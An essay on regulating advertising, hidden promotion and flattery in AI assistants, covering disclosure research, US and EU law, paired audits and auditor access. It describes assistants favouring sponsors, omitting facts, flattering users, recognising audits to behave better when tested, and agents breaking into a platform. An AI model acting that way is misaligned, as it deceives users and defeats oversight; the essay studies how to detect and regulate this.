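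It is unclear how much of this applies to AI. A language model has no conscience to ease, and people may not mind offending one, although many participants in the goodbye experiment stayed polite to a chatbot that pressed them to stay. But the deployer's staff might write a pushier system prompt if they felt that the label had given users fair warning. A model trained to increase sales could also learn to exaggerate more when a label made users cautious. Nobody seems to have tested either possibility.

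Researchers also disagree about how well disclosure works between people. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) argue that disclosure works best in experiments where the adviser is unrealistically obviously lying. Inderst and Ottaviani expect some of the perverse effects to fade as advisers and customers get used to disclosure. In the book and fund experiments with chatbots, disclosure gave users little protection, though it did not clearly backfire.

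### What happened when Germany tightened its rules

A labelling rule can change how much conflicted advice people see, whereas a laboratory experiment holds that amount fixed. Ershov and Mitchell (2025) studied this on Instagram in *The Effects of Advertising Disclosure Regulations on Social Media*. In October 2016 German media authorities made clear that advertising disclosure rules covered social media, and fines followed in 2017. Spain had no comparable rules, so they compared how influencers' posts changed in the two countries. To identify hidden adverts, they used keywords such as "promo code" and programs trained on the text of labelled adverts.

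German influencers labelled many more adverts after the change, but they also posted 12% more sponsored content. Undisclosed adverts also made up a larger share of what followers saw. Likes and comments fell, which suggests that followers were worse off.

One explanation, from a model in Ershov and Mitchell's 2021 working paper, is that labelling some adverts makes the hidden ones more believable. Suppose 30 of every 100 posts are adverts and none has a label, so a follower gives any post a 30% chance of being an advert. If influencers then label 20 of the 30, only 10 of the 80 unlabelled posts are adverts, and the chance for an unlabelled post falls to 12.5%. In the German data, hidden adverts did gain likes relative to genuine posts.

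Likes are a crude measure of welfare, and a program that judges posts by their wording will misclassify some. Regulators may also find a few large deployers easier to police than thousands of influencers. In 2025, member groups of the European consumer organisation BEUC checked about 650 influencer posts and videos in 12 countries and found that hidden advertising was still widespread on social media.

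Similarly, clearly labelled adverts below an assistant's answer suggest that nobody has paid for the answer itself, which makes any promotion hidden in it more persuasive. A rule that covered only separate adverts could therefore make hidden promotion more profitable.

### What American and European law covers

The main rules in force in December 2026 cover unlabelled adverts much better than they cover flattery.

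| Rule | Separate advert | Promotion inside the answer | Omitted facts | Flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 5 of the FTC Act (US) | If unlabelled | If payment is hidden | If material and misleading | Rarely |
| Endorsement Guides (US) | If it looks like independent opinion | Probably | Only the payment | No |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (EU) | If unlabelled | If payment is hidden | If material and misleading | Rarely |
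| Digital Services Act (EU) | On online platforms | On online platforms | No | No |
| AI Act's ban on manipulation (EU) | Rarely | If significant harm is likely | If significant harm is likely | If significant harm is likely |

**United States.** Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans unfair or deceptive commercial practices. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) describes a test under which an omission can be deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer in a material way. Wu and colleagues add that the FTC has objected to unfair price comparisons and to repeated prompts that wear people down. An assistant that hides a fare or a commission could therefore break the law. Flattery, such as calling a user's business plan brilliant, is much harder to prosecute unless it helps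 to sell something.

The FTC's Endorsement Guides, last revised in 2023, explain how section 5 applies to recommendations. An endorser must clearly disclose any connection to the seller that the audience wouldn't expect and that could affect how much weight they give the endorsement. This rule fits a paid recommendation from an assistant well. But the FTC wrote the Guides mainly with reviewers, celebrities and influencers in mind, and it is less clear whether a chatbot that speaks for its own deployer counts as an endorser.

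In *The Luring Test*, an FTC staff post, Atleson warns that people may believe a chatbot is on their side, and says companies should not use this trust to steer them into harmful decisions. Fenwick's *FTC Outlines Five Don'ts for AI Chatbots* reports the agency's advice not to put adverts into a chat without making clear that they are paid for. Staff advice isn't binding, but it shows companies what the agency might pursue.

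In 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement that would treat steering an AI's output away from a correct answer, without telling users, as potentially deceptive, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement*. The argument is that AI companies present their systems as giving the best answer they can. The proposal, open for comment until July 31, is partly about state AI laws, according to Covington's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). But the same argument would apply to an assistant that secretly favours a sponsor's blender.

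It might also let deployers favour sponsors as long as they said so openly. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* notes that users can expect accuracy by default only if the company hasn't told them otherwise. Users' protection would then depend on how well the disclosure worked.

Ji and colleagues report that Senator Edward Markey questioned seven large AI companies in 2026 about their advertising safeguards. He also introduced the Youth AI Privacy Act, which would ban chatbot advertising to minors. A ban makes sense for children who might not understand a label. Whether it would cover promotion inside an answer depends on what counts as advertising, and it would not apply to adverts shown to adults. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

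**European Union.** The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans traders from giving consumers search results without clearly disclosing adverts or payments for a higher ranking. The ban has applied since May 2022, and regulators needn't prove that a particular consumer was misled. The Directive defines ranking without regard to the technology, so the ban probably covers a chatbot that answers a request for flights by listing a sponsor first. It is less certain to cover one product suggested in the middle of a long conversation, but the Directive's more general rules against misleading omissions and hidden commercial intent could apply.

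Enforcement of disclosure rules matters as much as their wording. Radtke notes that private parties enforce influencer disclosure law in Germany, while a public authority does so in the United States. Private enforcement doesn't depend on an agency's budget, but someone still has to discover the hidden payment.

The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to label each advert, identify who paid for it, and explain the main factors behind their recommendations. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores its users' content and distributes it to the public. A chatbot that writes a private answer doesn't obviously do this, although an assistant inside an online marketplace is more closely connected to a platform. A chatbot that searches the web might instead count as a search engine. The labelling rule doesn't cover search engines, but if the European Commission designates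 one as "very large", the company that runs it must publish an archive of its adverts and assess the risks its service creates.

The AI Act applies to chatbots more directly. Since February 2025 it has banned purposefully manipulative or deceptive AI techniques, and the ban could in principle cover omissions and flattery. However, Greubel and colleagues point out that the ban's conditions are demanding. The technique must impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Steering someone in financial trouble towards a payday loan might qualify, but overcharging a wealthy traveller for a flight probably wouldn't. Since August 2026 the Act has also required companies to make sure users know they are talking to an AI, but this doesn't tell users whose interests the AI serves.

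The planned Digital Fairness Act could fill some of these gaps. In 2025 the Commission consulted the public on problems including manipulative and addictive design, influencer marketing and unfair personalisation. It scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states must agree on a text before it can become law. Rules on addictive design might then apply to the companion apps that pressure users to stay.

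### Could labels work better?

More explicit wording may not be enough. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population after seeing a suggested figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some read that the person who supplied the figure wanted them to answer too high or too low, some got a vague warning, and others read that the figure was random. The suggested figures strongly influenced the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

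A label on a product can at least give users something to act on. A traveller who reads "We earn $135 if you book this flight and nothing if you book the other" can tell which way the advice may lean and how strong the incentive is. The bank's disclosure in the fund experiment gave neither piece of information. But a precise label may also lead people to reject a suitable product just because the adviser earns a lot from it, as Inderst and Ottaviani note. Deployers also have a reason to keep labels inconspicuous. Ji and colleagues cite an experiment by Qin and colleagues (2026) in which disclosing an advert for a product that users were looking for made the AI seem less neutral and reduced their trust in it.

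Timing seems more promising. In follow-ups to the dice experiment, Loewenstein and colleagues found that people were less likely to follow bad advice if they had time to think before choosing or could choose in private. A shopping assistant could show the commission before its recommendation and leave a pause before an expensive purchase. Checkout inside the chat is convenient for small purchases like toothpaste, but it removes that pause, which is risky when someone is choosing a pension.

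Showing an unsponsored alternative is probably the best improvement, because it also discloses facts. A traveller who sees a $1,350 sponsored flight beside a similar $600 one doesn't have to estimate how far the commission has distorted the advice. Loewenstein and colleagues found that a second opinion helped people discount biased advice, but only when both opinions arrived together, labels showed which adviser had a conflict and which did not, and the biased advice was clearly biased.

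A deployer could defeat this by comparing the sponsored product with a poor alternative, so a rule would have to specify the alternative, for example the cheapest available product that meets the user's stated requirements. This works well for flights and index funds, which differ mostly in price, but less well for novels. The comparison should also include the option of buying nothing.

Flattery is harder to label because there may be no payment to disclose. Almost every business profits when customers return, so a notice that the deployer does too would not help users judge a particular answer. Someone asking about a business plan would learn more if the assistant gave the strongest reasons against it alongside the praise.

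## Auditing, separation and duties of loyalty

A sponsorship label leaves the assistant's advice unchanged and relies on the user to discount it. Rules can also address the advice itself. They can require tests of what the assistant recommends, keep sponsors' money separate from whatever shapes its answers, or legally require the deployer to put users first. Most of these rules work only if somebody can tell when an assistant is favouring a sponsor.

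### A paired audit

One answer can't show whether a commission influenced it. But if the assistant answers the same questions with and without a commercial instruction, and nothing else differs, the instruction must explain any consistent difference. An audit on this principle has five steps:

1. The auditor writes a varied set of questions, and decides in advance what counts as recommending a product and which facts a good answer should include.
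2. For each question, a random draw decides which products are sponsored, as in the flight-booking experiments by Wu and colleagues.
3. The assistant answers each question twice, in fresh conversations. One system prompt asks it to favour the sponsors and the other doesn't. The model version, the product list and the description of the user stay the same.
4. Someone who doesn't know which prompt produced which answer records the recommended product, its price and any missing facts.
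5. The auditor compares the two answers to each question and calculates the average gap in recommendations, omissions and prices, with a margin of error for each.

The random draw also helps measure omissions. A blender with a weak motor will be sponsored in only some conversations. If the assistant mentions the motor in 80% of answers when the maker isn't paying and 55% when it is, the payment accounts for the 25-point drop.

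The margin of error depends on the pairs in which the two answers disagree. Suppose that in 90 of 1,000 pairs only the instructed assistant recommends a sponsored product, and in 40 pairs only the other one does. The gap is 50 in 1,000, or 5 percentage points, and the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(90 + 40 − 50²/1,000) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.022

The true gap is therefore probably about 3 to 7 points. Maier and colleagues used paired answers to test the effect of asking for a comparison table. In 465 of 1,000 pairs, the model recommended the sponsored flight only when it wasn't asked for a table, and in 6 pairs only when it was. That is a gap of 46 points, with a margin of error of about 3.

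### How many conversations it takes

If one product in five is sponsored at random, an impartial assistant will recommend a sponsored one about 20% of the time. An auditor who wants to detect a rise to 25% might accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of catching a real rise. If the two versions of the assistant answer separate sets of questions, each needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) ÷ (0.25 − 0.20)² ≈ 1,090 conversations

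The 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the two risks the auditor accepts, and the middle bracket measures how much the answers vary by chance. The formula divides by the square of the rise, so smaller rises take many more conversations to detect. Detecting a rise to 22.5% takes about 4,200 conversations per version.

Pairing can reduce these numbers considerably. If the instruction moves 6% of answers towards a sponsor and 1% move the other way, about 220 pairs are enough. But models often give different answers to the same question. If two answers to one question are no more alike than answers to different questions, pairing doesn't help and the auditor needs about 1,100 pairs.

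Wu and colleagues used 100 conversations per condition. With that many per version, a 5-point rise would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way. That sample was big enough to detect the large effects they found, but it would miss a slight tilt that could still be worth a lot to a deployer with millions of users.

These margins account only for chance, and the choice of judge can matter more, as Maier and colleagues found. A judge that has the same error rates on both versions makes a real gap look smaller but doesn't create a false one. If it recognises 90% of sponsored recommendations and wrongly flags 10% of the others, a true gap of 5 points looks like 4. A judge that errs more often on one version can produce a gap where none exists.

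The assistant may also change during the audit. GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight much less often in the replication than Maier and colleagues had inferred from the original study, and they suspect OpenAI had changed the model behind the name. An auditor should therefore run both versions at the same time and repeat the audit after updates. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), which develops a way to test models for unfairness with fewer questions, argues that system updates make repeated audits necessary.

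### What an assistant should have to pass

A small gap shows that the commercial instruction does little harm, but the advice could still be bad. Even unsponsored chatbots can steer people, as they did in Zac and Gal's clothing experiment. An audit therefore also needs a fixed standard, such as the share of users unsuited to a product whom the assistant tells to buy it.

In the running example, users gain on average 0.3 minus 0.7 times the share of unsuited users to whom the assistant recommends the product. If an audit certifies that this share is at most 1/7, users gain at least 0.2 on average. If it certifies the deployer's preferred rule, under which the share is 3/7, it doesn't guarantee them any gain.

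The auditor also has to allow for chance when setting the pass mark. In a test with 500 users whom the product doesn't suit, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true recommendation rate is below 1/7 only if the assistant recommends the product to 58 of them (11.6%) or fewer.

A trusted certificate makes cheating more profitable. Once users believe in the 1/7 standard, they buy whenever the assistant recommends the product. A deployer that secretly told everybody to buy would then earn 1 commission per user instead of 0.4. If audits caught half of such deployers, the fine would have to exceed 1.2 commissions per user to make cheating unprofitable. Occasional audits with small fines could therefore leave users worse off than no audits, because users who would otherwise be skeptical would trust the recommendations.

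### What outsiders can test

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks as auditors and varied what each one had access to. In one task, the auditor estimated how differently a simple prediction program treated two groups of people. Asking more questions helped much more than having access to the program's internal calculations, because the answers already contained the information the auditor needed. A sponsorship gap is also a difference between two averages, so outsiders can probably measure it by asking enough questions, if they know who the sponsors are.

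In another task, the audited company sometimes substituted the program's answer to a different question. An auditor who saw only the final answers, however many, could do no better than guess which were substitutes. A deployer could similarly show its auditor a clean version of an assistant and give users a different one.

Goyal and colleagues also tried to detect lies told by four language models. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, automated auditors with access to the models' internal calculations scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on, but averaged 0.67 on other kinds. That is a poor basis for certifying a sales assistant, which in any case is more likely to leave out a fact than to lie about it.

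Different questions about an assistant require different evidence:

| Question | Evidence an auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Do answers favour known sponsors? | Many conversations through the public app |
| Does an instruction cause this? | The system prompt, and a way to run the assistant without the instruction |
| Did the search leave out better products? | Logs of what it found and discarded |
| Did training reward sales or time spent? | The reward rules and the data behind them |
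| Does the assistant treat some users differently? | Real users' conversations, with their consent |
| Did revenue decide which model to launch? | Results of launch experiments and records of the decision |

An outsider can run a full paired audit only on a model that anyone can rent or download, as Wu and colleagues did. Outsiders can't remove the deployer's instruction from a live shopping assistant. The nearest substitute is to compare the assistant's answers before and after a sponsor starts or stops paying, but the sponsor may also change its price or product at that time.

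Deployers can dispute what outsiders find. Auditors often build a "mimic", a program that imitates the company's system, and examine that instead. The company can then blame an awkward result on the choice of mimic. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) revisits an audit of Amazon's product recommendations by the news organisation The Markup. The paper's direct analysis of the recommendations showed that whether Amazon itself sold a product was an important factor, which the mimics had not revealed.

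Companies resist giving auditors deeper access because it could expose trade secrets and users' private data, and they may limit access even after a serious incident. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. An advertising audit under the same restrictions would reveal little.

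### Assistants that recognise an audit

An assistant may behave better when it is being tested. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test, and a deployer could similarly program an assistant to recognise accounts that ask hundreds of tidy shopping questions and never buy anything. This can also happen without anyone intending it, since models increasingly recognise evaluations on their own. Auditors can make their tests harder to detect by using the public app, spreading questions over many ordinary-looking accounts and not announcing when they will test. They can also compare the results with conversations that real users have donated. If the assistant recommends sponsored products much more often to real users than to the test accounts, the test accounts probably aren't representative.

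Personalisation causes a similar problem without any cheating, because an assistant may mistreat only a few vulnerable users, as the models trained by Williams and colleagues did. If a shopping assistant recommended sponsored products to all of a vulnerable 2% of users and to 20% of everyone else, the overall rate would be 21.6%, only 1.6 points higher than if it treated the vulnerable users like everyone else. A simple comparison would need about 10,000 conversations per version to detect that difference, while an auditor who tested vulnerable users separately would need very few. But it is hard to know which users to pick, and fresh accounts don't help because they have no history for the assistant to exploit.

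### Keeping adverts away from the model

An answer can't favour sponsors if nothing that shapes it contains information about them. OpenAI applies part of this separation to ChatGPT, whose model can't see the adverts unless the user shares one to ask a question. *Sponsored Questions and How to Auction Them* (2025) reports a precedent in search. Most popular search engines have policies against letting advertising revenue influence the queries they suggest, although Google makes an exception for some suggestions on publishers' pages.

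Some researchers are working on the opposite approach. *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) includes a prompt with instructions to answer in three sentences, name the advertiser once and "connect the answer and the advertisement very naturally". A separation rule would prohibit this design and is fairly easy to define.

Outside tests of the separation between adverts and answers are encouraging but limited. Adblock Plus' *Ads inside AI* (2026) found that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot sometimes recommended a competitor of the brand advertised below the answer. The company sells advert blocking, so it has no obvious reason to flatter the deployers, but it tested only a small number of sessions on new accounts. An answer that recommends a competitor clearly wasn't written to favour that advertiser, though this doesn't rule out subtler influence elsewhere.

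The main weakness of separation is that advertising revenue can shape a model that never receives an advert as input. Suppose two candidate models are equally helpful, but one tends to end its answers with something the user might buy, and so earns 3.3 cents per conversation instead of 3. A deployer that chooses by revenue will launch that one. Tech Policy Press' *Advertising Is Coming to AI. It's Going to Be a Disaster* warns that systems judged by advertising revenue could develop ways of influencing people that no engineer designed.

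A thorough rule would also keep advertising revenue out of training rewards and launch decisions. It would have to cover the tools an assistant uses too, since *Ads for Agents* found adverts in the results some tools return. Separation makes less sense for a shop's own assistant, which has to know what the shop sells, though the shop could still hide its profit margins from the model.

Separation also usually stops adverts from influencing answers but still lets conversations help to select the adverts. If users allow it, ChatGPT's advert system also draws on their past chats and memories. Giella (2026) reports in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* that a bill in the state would restrict the use of chat logs for advertising, training and profiling. The bill was still in committee in November 2026. It would protect users from adverts aimed at their insecurities,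 but not from biased answers to their questions.

### Publishing the system prompt

Anyone who can read a system prompt can easily recognise an instruction to favour three airlines, and publishing the prompt costs the deployer almost nothing. Anthropic began publishing the system prompts of its Claude apps in 2024. Elon Musk's company xAI did the same for its assistant, Grok, in May 2025, after an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt caused a scandal. Salvi and colleagues favour independent audits of system prompts, which would let an inspector read parts that a company has good reason to keep private.

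To show that the published prompt is still in use, a deployer could give an auditor a digital fingerprint of the prompt used in each conversation. This fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters a word of the prompt. The auditor would still have to verify that the code came from the live system.

Prompts that look innocent are harder to deal with. A reader can't tell whether "Recommend products from the preferred list" is biased without knowing how products get onto the list. Publishing prompts would stop the easiest and crudest form of steering, but it might push a determined deployer towards less visible forms, such as training.

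### A duty of loyalty

Someone who acts for another person often owes them a fiduciary duty, which includes putting that person's interests first. Owens and Law want to extend this duty to AI agents. They point out that an estate agent can't represent both the seller, who wants a high price, and the buyer, who wants a low one. Under this duty, an assistant booking a holiday would have to find the cheapest flight that met the traveller's needs, not the one that paid the largest commission.

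A duty of loyalty is attractive because it is broad. It covers an omitted flaw, a rigged product search and a misleading question without a separate rule for each, and it leaves the deployer to work out how to comply. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a narrower duty of care for chatbot companies. That duty requires reasonable steps to prevent harms such as a chatbot encouraging a teenager's suicide. It would hardly cover selling someone a safe flight for twice the necessary price, which a duty of loyalty would forbid.

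Companies may object that loyalty is too hard to specify for a system they don't fully understand. Owens and Law reply that this would be a reason not to deploy the system. Their standard seems too strict, because nobody can guarantee a human adviser's loyalty either, and courts mostly consider whether the adviser acted reasonably. For an AI system, a court could consider whether the deployer removed commissions from the prompt, tested for bias and corrected any it found.

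A duty of loyalty is also hard to apply to shops. Customers don't expect a sales assistant in one supermarket to send them to another, and shops would probably stop offering AI assistants if a law required this. The duty fits best where an assistant presents itself as the user's adviser or spends the user's money.

Finance shows how such a duty can weaken in practice. American investment advisers owe clients a fiduciary duty, but for many conflicts of interest they can satisfy it through full disclosure and informed consent, which brings back the problems with disclosure. In July 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the industry, proposed a stricter rule for brokers and advisers that use predictive technology, including AI, with investors. If the technology put the firm's interests ahead of investors', the firm would have had to eliminate or neutralise the effect,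 not just disclose it.

Critics objected that the proposal defined technology so broadly that it could cover an ordinary spreadsheet. The SEC withdrew it in June 2025, along with 13 other unfinished proposals. Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* reports that Democrats on a House committee have since asked the SEC's chairman how the agency views investment advice from AI agents. New York regulators want to know who pays for AI assistants' recommendations of credit cards and bank accounts, according to PYMNTS's *New York Regulators Examine the Business Behind AI Financial Advice* (2026).

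A duty of loyalty can also be enforced only if someone discovers the breach, which is unlikely with credence goods such as pensions, whose quality customers struggle to judge even after buying them. Paired audits could provide evidence of a breach by showing a pattern across thousands of answers that no single customer could see.

### Bans for some users and topics

A ban on commercial promotion makes most sense where users are least able to protect themselves, because it doesn't rely on their caution. Maier and colleagues argue that if an assistant sends someone in financial distress to a payday lender, comparison tables and price-comparison sites won't help, because that person is in no position to shop around.

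OpenAI already keeps ChatGPT's adverts away from sensitive conversations and from accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18. To identify minors, it combines the age on the account with a prediction based on signals such as usual times of use and topics of conversation. The prediction will make mistakes, and showing adverts to a minor is more serious than withholding them from an adult. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are minors, and the system recognises 90% of them but mistakes 5% of adults for minors. Ten minors would still see adverts, and 45 adults would miss some. A regulator could therefore reasonably insist on a system that errs towards treating users as minors.

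Topics are harder to separate. Someone asking how to buy insulin before the rent is due is asking about both health and money. If the rule covers only labelled adverts, the assistant can still recommend a sponsor's loan in its answer. An advertising ban also would not stop a companion app from pressuring a teenager to keep chatting.

### Charging advertisers for bad recommendations

Another approach is to change the payments so that advertisers gain when users do. *From Conversations to Mechanisms* (Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues, 2026) studies a shopping assistant that recommends advertisers' products over several rounds of conversation. Each advertiser knows what a sale is worth to it and has some private information about what the user would like.

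In a one-round example, laptop A would earn its maker 3 and be worth 1 to the user after subtracting the price. Laptop B would earn its maker 2 and be worth 4 to the user. In an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, A's maker wins and pays 2, although B would create a larger total gain (6 rather than 4).

Now suppose the assistant charges each maker for the loss that recommending its product causes everyone else. Recommending A would give the user 1, while recommending B would give the user and B's maker a total of 6, so A's maker would have to pay 5. That is more than the 3 it would earn, so it no longer wants the recommendation, and the user gets B.

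The makers could still exaggerate how well their laptops suit the user. Bergemann and colleagues deal with this by making payments depend on whether the user then buys, leaves or asks another question. They prove that each advertiser then does best by reporting truthfully if the others do, and that the assistant makes the recommendations with the largest total gain.

However, the deployer may prefer the ordinary auction. In the example, it would earn 2 from A's maker but nothing from B's, because recommending B leaves nobody else worse off. Bergemann and colleagues develop versions that leave the platform with a surplus, but these need certain conditions to also guarantee that advertisers want to take part.

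The recommendation with the largest total gain may also not be the best one for the user. If A earned its maker 8 instead of 3, the scheme would recommend A, because 8 + 1 is more than 2 + 4. The maker would pay its charge of 5 and still profit, while the user would get 1 instead of 4. A purchase is also weak evidence that a product suits someone if the assistant talked them into it. Feedback from returns or later satisfaction would improve the scheme, but it wouldn't solve the problem for pensions and other credence goods.

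### When only the user pays

If only users pay for an assistant, it has no sponsor to favour. Charging users directly is the simplest way to remove commissions, and no inspector has to estimate how much bias is acceptable. But people who can't afford a subscription would lose a service that adverts now fund, and a flat fee still gives the deployer a reason to have the assistant flatter users.

Billing by the token, a word or piece of a word, creates another conflict, because companies that rent out models this way, as most do, earn more from longer answers. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) develops an outside audit to detect providers that pad their answers. The audit adds a harmless request for step-by-step reasoning to a set of questions, 20 by default. Twenty may be enough because padding affects every answer, whereas a slight bias towards a sponsor is detectable only across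 many answers. Users could also avoid the problem by paying a fixed price for a completed task, although an agent paid for attempts has a reason to overstate its chances of success.

### Auditing flattery

A sycophancy audit can randomise whose work the assistant is judging, since there is no sponsor to randomise. The auditor submits the same business plan both as the user's own and as a stranger's. If the plan has five serious weaknesses, and the assistant mentions an average of four when the plan is a stranger's but only three when it is the user's own, then flattery deprives the user of an average of one warning per plan. The assistant can reasonably use a gentler tone with the author, but it should list the same weaknesses.

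The auditor can also reverse the user's opinion, so that one user thinks the plan is sound and another thinks it is flawed. This test needs more care because an experienced baker's opinion about a bakery is evidence, and a sensible adviser would give it some weight. The auditor can avoid this problem by using questions with a known answer, or opinions from users who show no sign of expertise.

Neither test shows whether flattery leads to worse decisions. An auditor could repeat Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment and add a less sycophantic chatbot, to see whether people benefit less from the advice of the deployer's usual model. This requires hundreds of human participants, so it would be more practical as an occasional study than as a check on every update.

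A regulator could require deployers to run the cheaper tests on every candidate model before launch, and to keep the scores with their usage and revenue figures. OpenAI promises not to optimise ChatGPT for time spent, and these records would help an inspector check whether it keeps that promise.
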